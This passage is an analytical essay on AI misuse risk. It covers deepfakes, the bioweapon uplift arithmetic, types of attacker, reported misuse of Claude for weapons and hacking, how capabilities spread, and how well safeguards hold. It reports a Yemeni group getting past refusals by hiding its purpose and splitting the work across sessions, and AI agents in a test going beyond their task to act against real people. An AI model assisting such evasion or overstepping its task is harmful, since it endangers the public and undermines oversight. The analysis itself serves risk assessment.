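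There is only weak evidence that this is already happening on a large scale. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly did not when it was a video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so video may now offer less protection against false denials. However, viewers can also judge a recording by who published it and whether other evidence agrees. Trump's claim was easy to refute because thousands of people had attended the rally and many had filmed it. A lone recording of a private conversation has no such support, so it would lose the most value as evidence.

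Sceptics also argue that production was never the main limit on political falsehood. People tend to accept claims that suit what they already believe, and a misleading caption on a real photograph can convince them as well as a deepfake can. There were already more false stories than anyone had time to read. On this view, making more of them changes little unless they also reach an audience. The weak results of the 2026 advertisements and of most of the operations Anthropic found support this. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages tend to differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

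This is a strong objection to claims about elections, but it does not apply to fraud or sexual abuse. The fraudsters who targeted Arup needed to deceive only one person. A blackmailer also needs to reach only the victim, and can send the images to a few of the victim's friends or relatives without using a social network. For these crimes, cheaper production leads fairly directly to more harm.

Even if diffuse harm did add up to a catastrophe, society would have more chances to correct its mistakes than in a single event with mass deaths. Fraud produces victims and data from the start, so banks can respond by delaying large transfers, and companies can require a call to a known number before paying. The first successful engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone learned from it. Lost trust is harder to repair than lost money, and its slow decline may never prompt an emergency response,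 but it still leaves years to act.

Fake media could also contribute to mass deaths indirectly. A forged video of an atrocity might set off ethnic violence, or a fake order might reach an army during a crisis between nuclear powers. The outcome would depend on how tense the situation already was and whether anyone checked the fake in time.

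## Who would misuse AI, and for what

The fourth premise of the argument is that some people would use capable AI systems for harm and will get access to them. Many people want to steal, blackmail or spy, but far fewer want to kill thousands of strangers. The catastrophic version of the argument depends on what those few could do with AI.

### Two nearly separate groups

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) argues that few people have been both able and willing to cause mass deaths. Only a small share of the population has the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those people would want to. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. If an AI model could take the expert's place, anyone with access to the model would have such a coach. Karnofsky is married to the president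 of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the danger grows with the number of people able to carry out an attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that one person in a million is willing to do so. Among 30,000 able people, the expected number of attackers is 0.03, which means about a 3% chance that at least one exists. If AI raised the number of able people to 30 million and the share who were willing stayed the same, the expected number of attackers would be 30.

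The starting figure of about 30,000 comes from congressional testimony, cited by Karnofsky, on how many people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. He notes that others might put the number lower. Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague estimated 40 to 70, and he also thinks AI cannot easily discover how a new organism spreads.

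They disagreed partly about whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. If Montague is right, most people with the relevant training lack either the equipment or the privacy to use it, and a chatbot can't supply either. AI could then give millions more people the knowledge, but few would be able to act on it.

### Are experts less willing than other people?

The calculation assumes that today's experts and the people AI would enable are equally willing to attack. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that experts are less willing. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that AI would give the same ability to a "disturbed loner" who lacks these reasons to hold back.

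Some highly capable people do turn to violence. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Amodei thinks that the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins was probably behind the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes Amodei acknowledging evidence that many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated". An engineering degree doesn't give a terrorist a virologist's skills, so this evidence doesn't refute Amodei's argument, but it does count against the simple view that violent people lack ability.

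Righetti makes the opposite assumption in his model of lone attackers. He estimates that about 0.3 per million biology PhDs with laboratory training would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million other people. He assumes that AI coaching would double the rates for the two less qualified groups and leave the PhDs' rate unchanged. That assumption makes sense if people seldom plan an attack they cannot imagine carrying out.

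The table shows how much this disagreement matters. All its figures are invented, and in every row one in a million of the newly able people is willing to do harm.

| Willingness of today's 30,000 experts | Expected attackers today | With 30 million able people | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in a million | 0.003 | 30 | about 10,000-fold |
| 1 in a million | 0.03 | 30 | 1,000-fold |
| 10 in a million | 0.3 | 30 | about 100-fold |

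The experts' willingness to attack greatly affects the proportional increase in attackers but barely affects the final number, because almost all the attackers in the last situation are newcomers. That number therefore depends mostly on how many newcomers are willing, and the past behaviour of experts is weak evidence of that.

The rarity of past attacks is weak evidence even about experts. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and related fields every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Suppose 30,000 people had been able to start an epidemic throughout the past 25 years, or 750,000 person-years, and none had tried. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as $3/750{,}000$, or 4 in a million a year. That is four times the invented rate of one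 in a million and 13 times Righetti's estimate for PhDs.

Righetti's estimates are much less alarming than the invented example, in which AI coaching raises the number of people able to engineer a virus to 30 million. He thinks it could raise the number from about 89,000 to 981,000. He also gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. Dividing his yearly epidemic risk by that 20% implies roughly one attack every 130 years today and one every 20 years with AI coaching.

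### Choosing a weapon and finishing it

People who want to kill may not choose a virus. The biosecurity practitioners Olvera interviewed regard biological weapons as bad weapons, because an attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side in advance would reveal the plan. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. Olvera adds that AI's help with planning makes those attacks easier too, so AI does not yet make biological weapons much more attractive by comparison.

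This last step is doubtful. Guns are already easy to use, so an AI adviser would add little to a shooting. If the same adviser removed the main obstacle to making a virus, a virus would become an option for most attackers, who can't consider one now. Whether they would choose it depends on their aims. Olvera's reasoning fits a group that wants territory or political concessions much better than a sect that wants the world to end.

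Amodei says the best objection to his own view is the gap between what models make possible and what bad actors actually do. A biological attack may infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and could take months of patient work even with an AI guide. Karnofsky has in mind an attacker with perhaps $50,000 and six months, which excludes most people who act on impulse.

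If only one in ten of the 30 willing people in the invented example chose a biological weapon, and only one in five of those finished the work, the expected number of attackers would fall to $30 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The same reductions would apply to today's 0.03, so AI would still multiply the expected number of attackers by a thousand. The increase would be smaller if the newcomers were less patient than the experts, which seems likely because finishing a doctorate takes patience.

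Amodei replies that attackers' preferences are flimsy protection. Their motives can change, and ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 have been willing to prepare for a long time. He thinks biological attacks probably would not happen as soon as they became widely possible, but that the risk of a major one is serious when added up across millions of people and several years. Karnofsky is more tentative. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he described the pairing of a school shooter's motives with an expert's skill as speculation, but still ranked it high among AI risks.

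### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, is the case both sides cite most often. Philipp Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological programme the most extensive yet uncovered from a non-state group. The sect had plenty of money and its own scientists, but its attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax failed.

*AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes these failures to a lack of expertise rather than money. Aum Shinrikyo grew a vaccine strain of anthrax, hoping it would be lethal, and its nerve gas was impure. On this reading, the sect was willing and well funded, and lacked only the expertise that an AI adviser might supply. The article adds that technical help would have made the sect's weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal". That is too strong, at least for the subway attack. Transformer estimates that a more effective release could have killed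 hundreds of people, potentially thousands, or one to two orders of magnitude more than the 13 or 14 who died.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the main study of the sect's weapons, drew on insiders' accounts and also supports sceptics. When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, presented its first edition, he said that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his team's conclusion that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. If manual skill was what the sect's biologists lacked, better advice would have helped them less.

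Both explanations are probably partly right. Growing a harmless strain is a planning error, like the unworkable choices that stopped many novices in Active Site's DNA assembly task. A good adviser might have caught it, but the sect's own educated members could have too. Nobody can tell whether the sect would have listened to a chatbot, or what would have gone wrong next.

The Aum Shinrikyo case is clearer evidence about motive. Bleek found that repeated failures did not dissuade the sect, so at least one group chose biological weapons and persisted with them for years. However, the sect did its worst damage with a chemical weapon, as Olvera's practitioners would expect. It also had laboratories and followers, so it is a poor guide to lone attackers. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the failed programme a key data point because there are so few others.

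### What different attackers have to lose

Deterrence works by making an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. If $G$ is what the attacker gains, $q$ the chance that someone identifies and punishes them, and $L$ what the punishment would cost them, a rational attacker holds back when:

$$G < q \times L$$

The table compares the main kinds of malicious actor in these terms. The categories overlap, since states hire criminals and sects recruit scientists.

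| Actor | Usual aims | Means | Exposure to deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | Revenge, attention, ideology | Little money, rarely specialist skill | Very low if they expect to die |
| Criminals | Money | Stolen or rented tools, some skilled members | High for mass killing, low for online crime across borders |
| Armed groups | Territory, political or religious goals | Funds, members, sometimes weapons workshops | Moderate if they hold territory, very low if they want an apocalypse |
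| States | Military advantage, secrets, control at home | Laboratories, budgets, trained staff | High for open attacks on strong rivals, low for repression |

Until now, the actors most able to cause harm have mostly had the most to lose. People worry about lone individuals because AI could make them more able to cause harm without giving them anything to lose. For criminals, AI mainly changes how many crimes are worth attempting. Extortionists have no reason to start a pandemic, since it would bring in no ransom and might kill them.

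States can already hire experts, but not always good ones. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky treats states as a separate threat from novices and worries about AI that could raise a moderately funded weapons programme to the level of a top team. Working with AI could also be easier and less risky than recruiting leading scientists to a secret project. Deterrence could still stop such a state from using the weapon, but it would not prevent accidents.

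Deterrence is weakest when a government uses AI against its own people, since the victims cannot punish it. Anthropic banned an Iran-linked account that had used Claude to design parts of a domestic surveillance platform, which combined number-plate recognition with the interception of mobile-phone identifiers. Amodei argues that autocracies have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that some of those people refuse to do the worst things. AI systems would remove that limit. He is probably more worried about governments or other powerful organisations using AI to seize or keep power than about lone attackers.

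AI also makes attackers harder to identify, which lowers $q$. Investigators used to infer from a sophisticated cyberattack that a state was probably responsible. Anthropic says this inference is no longer reliable, because lone hackers now run campaigns that recently required a skilled team. A state's attack can therefore be mistaken for a lone hacker's, and a victim may retaliate against the wrong party.

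### AI as engineering labour for weapons

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes six cases in which people used Claude for conventional weapons or for the intelligence and procurement behind them. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The people who worked on the weapons themselves already had the hardware and the expertise. They used Claude to do the work of extra engineers, so those cases are not examples of AI turning novices into experts.

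The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude instead of human programmers to develop guidance software. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and divided the work among separate sessions.

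The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude to help work out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. But by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

One of the Russian cases was a project to build a swarm of small exploding drones. The developers designed the software to let the drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. They claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies, which Anthropic could not confirm. Anthropic concluded that they were a small freelance team rather than a state body. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them had done only ordinary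 freelance work.

Two Chinese cases looked more like routine defence work. In one, someone had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, then had it act as a hostile reviewer and used its criticism to improve the next draft. In the other, a researcher built software for planning attacks on radar and air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

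Whether all this counts as malicious use is debatable. All of it broke Anthropic's rules, which forbid weapons development, but engineers in many countries do similar work legally and believe they are defending their country. Brundage and colleagues judge harm from the victim's point of view. By that standard, the drone swarm, which the developers planned around front-line areas of Ukraine, would count as malicious use, and so would many weapons that Ukraine uses against Russia.

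The cases show that AI can help attackers who already had the motive and knowledge. A small group can take on programming that once required hiring specialists, who are expensive and might reveal the plan. Anthropic cannot say how much time Claude saved, and it saw only part of each programme. These weapons are also far less destructive than a pandemic, so the cases are evidence that armed groups and military researchers want AI's help, but not that anyone is using it to attempt mass murder.

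### Judging how likely a misuse is

Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a way to organise such evidence. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. An assessor first names an AI system and a malicious use, and then investigates three things:

- **Plausibility:** whether the system can do the task at all. Testers try to make it do so, or to do something very similar.
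- **Performance:** how well the system does the task, and how much better or cheaper it is than the alternatives. Researchers use benchmarks, experiments and estimates of its value to an attacker.
- **Observed use:** whether anyone uses it this way in practice. The evidence comes from companies' monitoring, journalists' investigations and databases of incidents.

An armed group might use Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Before release, a tester could show that this was plausible by getting Claude to write flight software for a harmless vehicle, since Goldstein and Sastry accept success at a closely related task as evidence. A failed test would be less informative, because a better prompt or an added tool can bring out abilities that testers missed.

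The evidence on performance is weak. The rocket test apparently failed, but it is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the guidance software was the cause. There was also no similar group working without AI, so only a controlled trial, perhaps with a simulated vehicle, could measure how much AI helped.

Anthropic has caught a group misusing AI in this way. How common this is remains unknown, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that evidence about secret behaviour is always selective.

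The evidence that AI would help a lone novice start an epidemic is mixed. Models answer difficult virology questions well, which makes such misuse plausible, but laboratory trials of how novices perform with AI help are inconclusive. Nobody has reported such an attack, but that is only weak reassurance. If AI had already raised the rate to one attack every 20 years, which Righetti's estimates imply for a future with AI coaching, there would still be about an 85% chance of seeing none in three years. At the rate the estimates imply for today, one every 130 years, the chance would be about 98%.

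## How capabilities reach malicious actors, and what blocks them

The fourth premise also requires that people who want to do harm can get capable AI. New capabilities usually appear first at a few well-funded companies, then spread as computation becomes cheaper, developers publish their models' weights, and people steal or copy models. Safeguards slow this spread, and some work much better than others.

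### Why capabilities spread

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less of it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two trends in one formula. If a developer spends $i$ dollars on computation, the performance $p$ of the resulting model is:

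$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ converts dollars into computation, and $f_a$ converts computation into performance. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The performance effect helps the biggest spenders too, so they tend to reach each new capability first, even while older capabilities spread.

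Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years and that the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task halved every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of the task about 3.6-fold a year. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell at about that rate, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a drop of at least 3.8-fold a year.

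Language models followed the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3 by 2024. Meanwhile, OpenAI stayed ahead with GPT-4, on which it reportedly spent up to $100 million.

This order of events helps safety, because governments can watch a handful of large companies more easily than thousands of small ones. But a company may not notice a dangerous capability before its customers do. Some specialised models need little computation. The protein model AlphaFold took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, so a small group could be the first to build a dangerous biological tool.

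The leaders' advantage also protects the public less than it might seem to, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, and the access effect eventually makes one available.

### What falling prices mean for an attacker

Most malicious actors rent a model or run one that somebody else trained, so the cost of using a model matters more to them than the cost of training it. Roodman and Bye (2026) studied this cost for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their paper, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year.

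At that rate, a task that needs $100,000 of computation today would cost about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used more computation than most criminals could afford, and such a drop in price would remove much of that obstacle.

The rate of decline varies widely around the average. Prices fall fastest just after models first reach a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate slows to about 4.7-fold a year, which would cut the price of a capability from $100,000 to about $21,000 over the following year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates for two mathematics tests that range from about 3-fold to 24-fold a year. Some of the decline may come from AI companies selling below cost, as one reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article. Such a subsidy benefits attackers who rent a model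 but not those who run an open-weight model.

A good benchmark score is also much easier to achieve than a successful attack. A benchmark consists of separate questions, so a model can get a quarter of them wrong and still score 75%. An attack may fail because of one wrong step, and the attacker has no known answers to check each step against. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 had to check Claude's results because it sometimes invented passwords.

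Attackers also have costs that do not fall with the price of computation. Suppose an operation needs $100,000 of computation and $50,000 of equipment and human labour. After two years at Epoch AI's average rate, the price of the computation would fall by a factor of 169, to about $600, but the whole operation would still cost about $50,600, a third of the original price. A hacker who needs little besides computation could save almost the full cost, while someone trying to grow a pathogen might save very little.

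### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers no longer need an account with the developer to use it. Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier by how long ago a closed model first did equally well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general capability and counts only closed models that the public could use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports Epoch AI's comparison of hacking ability.

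| What the comparison measures | Date | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General capability, American models only | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | Not specified | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag changes with every release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and by 3 December the lag had grown by 29 days only because time had passed. Raschka found that several earlier open-weight models were about two to six months behind when they came out.

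Epoch AI's hacking figure predates the release of Kimi's weights, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI later found that Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. This implies that Kimi lagged by roughly five months in hacking when its weights came out.

These figures could understate the gap, since laboratories may have stronger unreleased models. They could also understate the difficulty of using an open-weight model, because the largest ones need expensive servers. However, Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

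#### Why a release is permanent

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can improve the model's filters, ban a customer or shut the model down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a developer gives up all of these options by publishing the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy, alter and share them without the developer's knowledge. If researchers later discover a dangerous ability, the developer cannot delete the copies other people hold.

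Open release has benefits, including independent research and less concentration of power in a few companies. Banning it would permanently give up these benefits to avoid a risk that is small for most models. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies recognise restrictions on open release as one of the strongest available safeguards, but that no clear procedure exists for deciding when to impose them.

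#### Does the lag give defenders time?

Pilz and colleagues argue that the months after a leading company discovers a dangerous capability and before that capability spreads are a critical period for society to prepare. Software companies can use a frontier model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a model that could find them. Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious software flaws disclosed by notable organisations that June, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

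The argument depends on how quickly defenders can act. Six months is long enough to write and distribute many software fixes, but probably too short to develop, test and stockpile a new vaccine. Pilz and colleagues also warn that in biology an attacker with a weaker model might beat a defender with a stronger one, since even an excellent protein model may not easily find a cure for a new toxin. Defenders have less time to prepare than the measured lag if the developer takes weeks to recognise what its model can do, or if attackers get into the closed model first.

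### Theft, resale and copying

Access to a model is the easiest thing to steal. Companies' software connects to AI models with API keys, which work like passwords, and the provider bills the key's owner for any use. Anthropic found that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had stolen such keys during several break-ins. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they compromised.

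A thief with a stolen access key can use the model at the victim's expense, so the price of computation is no obstacle, and looks like an established customer. Criminals have long resold access to networks they have broken into, and they can resell access to AI too. The buyer then needs neither the skill to steal a key nor an account that would pass the developer's checks. But the model still runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can spot suspicious requests and cancel the key.

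Stealing the weights is harder, but it is more serious because the developer loses control as completely as if it had published them. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. In 2023, Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request, which Bernardi and colleagues describe as a leak rather than a theft. A state that stole a frontier model would have more reason to keep it secret than to share it, so criminals might not gain access to it.

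A rival can also use distillation to copy much of a model's ability from its answers, without access to its weights. This takes money, expertise and a very large number of answers, so it suits companies and states better than lone attackers. The new model will have only the safeguards that the copier chooses to add, and other people can use it if the copier publishes it. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes one case of illicit distillation involving its most capable model families, Fable and Mythos.

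### The main safeguards

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) sorts developers' current measures into five kinds. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for policymakers from the same research organisation, concludes that no available method is fully reliable. However, the methods have different weaknesses and trade-offs.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it cannot stop | Cost to legitimate users |
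|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A model learning specialised dangerous facts | Harmful skills that grow out of ordinary knowledge | Less help for specialists in the same field |
| Refusal training | Openly harmful requests | Requests that look legitimate | Refusals of harmless questions |
| Monitoring | Repeated abuse on the developer's servers | Use of the model anywhere else | Less privacy, wrongly blocked requests |
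| Restricted access | Use by strangers | Abuse by trusted users, or by thieves | Delay or exclusion |
| Tests before release | The release of a model with a known danger | Dangers that the tests miss | Later access to new models |

#### Filtering and refusals

Filtering training data is the most durable of these measures once a model's weights are public, but it works better for biology than for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was still good at exploiting software flaws after Moonshot filtered its training data.

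Refusal training is inexpensive, works instantly, and probably deters many people who would give up after a first refusal. But refusals depend on how a request is worded, and a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker can ask the same biology question. Claude's safeguards blocked only part of the chikungunya work that Anthropic described.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing requests. Bernardi and colleagues report that even small teams can do this cheaply. They add that some developers leave safeguards out on purpose. The French company Mistral did this with some of its models so that users could choose their own moderation. As more companies build capable models, it becomes more likely that at least one will leave safeguards out, and refusal training by other developers does not prevent misuse of that company's models.

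#### Monitoring

A developer that runs its own model can automatically scan requests and answers, block the dangerous ones and investigate accounts that behave suspiciously. This catches patterns that aren't visible in any single request. All the cases in Anthropic's report were discovered this way or through related investigations, and Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each one.

David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers this the most encouraging part of the report. His *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) argues that the risks the report describes remain manageable because of investment in safeguards and detection. That is too optimistic about hacking, because the ShinyHunters affiliates and the European hacker had already broken into many organisations by the time Anthropic acted. The report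 also cannot show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, since it contains only cases that Anthropic caught.

Monitoring is still valuable when an attack takes a long time. A thief can copy a database in hours, but a novice trying to make a biological weapon might need a model's help for months, which gives the developer many more chances to notice.

Safeguards against misuse can also block harmless requests from ordinary users. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous model in early tests, while Anthropic described its safeguards as equally strong. If the new version stops just as much misuse on the same mix of requests, at least 55% of what the old version blocked was harmless. The result also suggests that developers can sometimes use better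 filters to block fewer harmless requests without accepting more risk.

#### Restricted access

Some developers offer their most dangerous capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic did this with Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, letting selected organisations use it to protect software. Vetting uses information that a filter doesn't have, such as where someone works and whether they have a good reason to ask. This is a large advantage in biology, where the same request can lead to a medicine or a poison.

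Vetting cannot show what a trusted person will do later. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, worked in biodefence and might well have passed it. Vetting also tends to favour large, well-known institutions. A student, a small security company or a scientist in a country that the developer does not serve may have a good reason to use the model but no way to get approval.

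#### Tests before release

Tests inform the decision to release a model, restrict it or add safeguards, but they don't block misuse themselves. Many companies have published policies that tie particular test results to particular safeguards, but Zhang notes that nobody knows whether they would keep these commitments under competitive pressure.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that a test can prove a model is dangerous but cannot prove it is safe. Anthropic acknowledged that same month that even extensive testing could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, but it released the model anyway.

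Testing for dangerous abilities can also cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it had resumed most of its work.

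#### Combining safeguards

Since each measure has gaps, developers use several at once and hope that one will catch what another misses. Zhang compares this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The comparison overstates the protection if the same people get past every measure.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 950 of 1,000 would-be attackers are amateurs and 50 are skilled. Each of three safeguards stops 90% of the amateurs who reach it but only 20% of the skilled attackers. On average, each safeguard would stop 86.5% of the whole group. Someone who assumed that the safeguards failed independently would expect $1{,}000 \times 0.135^3$, or two or three attackers, to get through. The correct figure is:

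$$950 \times 0.1^3 + 50 \times 0.8^3 \approx 27$$

Nearly all of the 27 are skilled. Safeguards of this kind would greatly reduce the danger from the lone novices who worry Amodei and Karnofsky, but would do much less against state intelligence services and experienced criminals.

### Have safeguards kept the best models from malicious actors?

The best evidence that safeguards block malicious actors comes from Anthropic, which found no malicious use of its stronger models, Fable and Mythos, between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one distillation case. Attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models instead. Anthropic says safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce those models' ability to perform harmful hacking tasks.

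This evidence covers only the misuse that one company detected on its own models. Fable 5 had also been public for less than three months by the end of August, so attackers had little time to adopt it. Some may have stayed with older models because those were cheaper and good enough for their purposes. The safeguards probably helped, but it is impossible to say how much.

Keeping attackers away from the best models did not prevent serious crimes, because the Russian-linked spies and the ShinyHunters affiliates used weaker ones. Those weaker models also improve. By October, Epoch AI's index of hacking ability rated Claude Opus 5.5 at 171, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview, according to Mantell and Stewart. Within about six months, a model from a family that attackers had already misused had overtaken one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Opus 5.5 may have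 better safeguards than its predecessors, so attackers might not be able to make full use of it.

Open-weight models have made the delay easier to measure. An attacker who could not use Mythos 5 in June could download Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and get roughly the same hacking ability, with no monitoring and no risk of a ban. Safeguards on closed models have therefore delayed attackers' access to this hacking ability by months. The access half of the fourth premise is well supported for hacking.

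Little evidence so far suggests that this access has made the average person less safe. Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents. But the polls came before the release of Kimi's weights and would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

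Access to dangerous biological capabilities is harder to judge. According to Zhang, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier models on a test of practical biological knowledge in August 2025. Keeping the frontier model closed would have withheld very little of what that test measured. Expert-level help with designing or producing a weapon is more worrying, and Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could give it to well-resourced attackers if the model had no safeguards. AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5 only on hacking, so it is unclear whether any open-weight model can give such help.

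## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Better AI also helps the people who protect computers and public health. Greater capability therefore makes misuse more dangerous only if attackers benefit more than defenders do, or sooner. The argument's fifth premise is that attackers do have this advantage, because defences do not keep pace.

Scholars of war call the relation between attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3, which favours the defender, whereas a ratio of 0.2 would favour the attacker. The same idea applies to attacks on a company's network or a population's health,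 although the costs are harder to count.

### When both sides invest more

Cheaper and better AI is like a larger budget for both attackers and defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how larger budgets affect the balance between the two, using formulas for an attacker's chance of success given each side's investment. In their simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a small army leaves gaps along a long border that an invader can use, but a large enough army can cover all of it.

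In software, the gaps are flaws that attackers can exploit. A simplified model, with invented figures, shows how the balance can shift. Suppose a program has $n$ flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability $q$. The defenders fix a share $f$ of the flaws they find before anyone can exploit them. The chance that attackers find at least one usable flaw is:

$$P = 1-\left[1-q(1-fq)\right]^n$$

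The table gives this chance for a program with ten flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attackers' chance if all discovered flaws get fixed | Attackers' chance if 90% get fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 65% |

With poor tools, neither side finds much. With moderately good tools, each side finds flaws that the other misses, which suits attackers because they need only one. With excellent tools, defenders find nearly everything, leaving almost nothing to exploit. But if one fix in ten doesn't arrive in time, the attackers' chance of success levels off at about 65%, however good the tools become.

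Search tools have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. If those scores applied to the ten-flaw program, the attackers' chance of success would have peaked and then fallen only to about 74%, even if defenders fixed every flaw they found. Real programs differ from benchmarks, so this only illustrates how long the dangerous middle stage could last.

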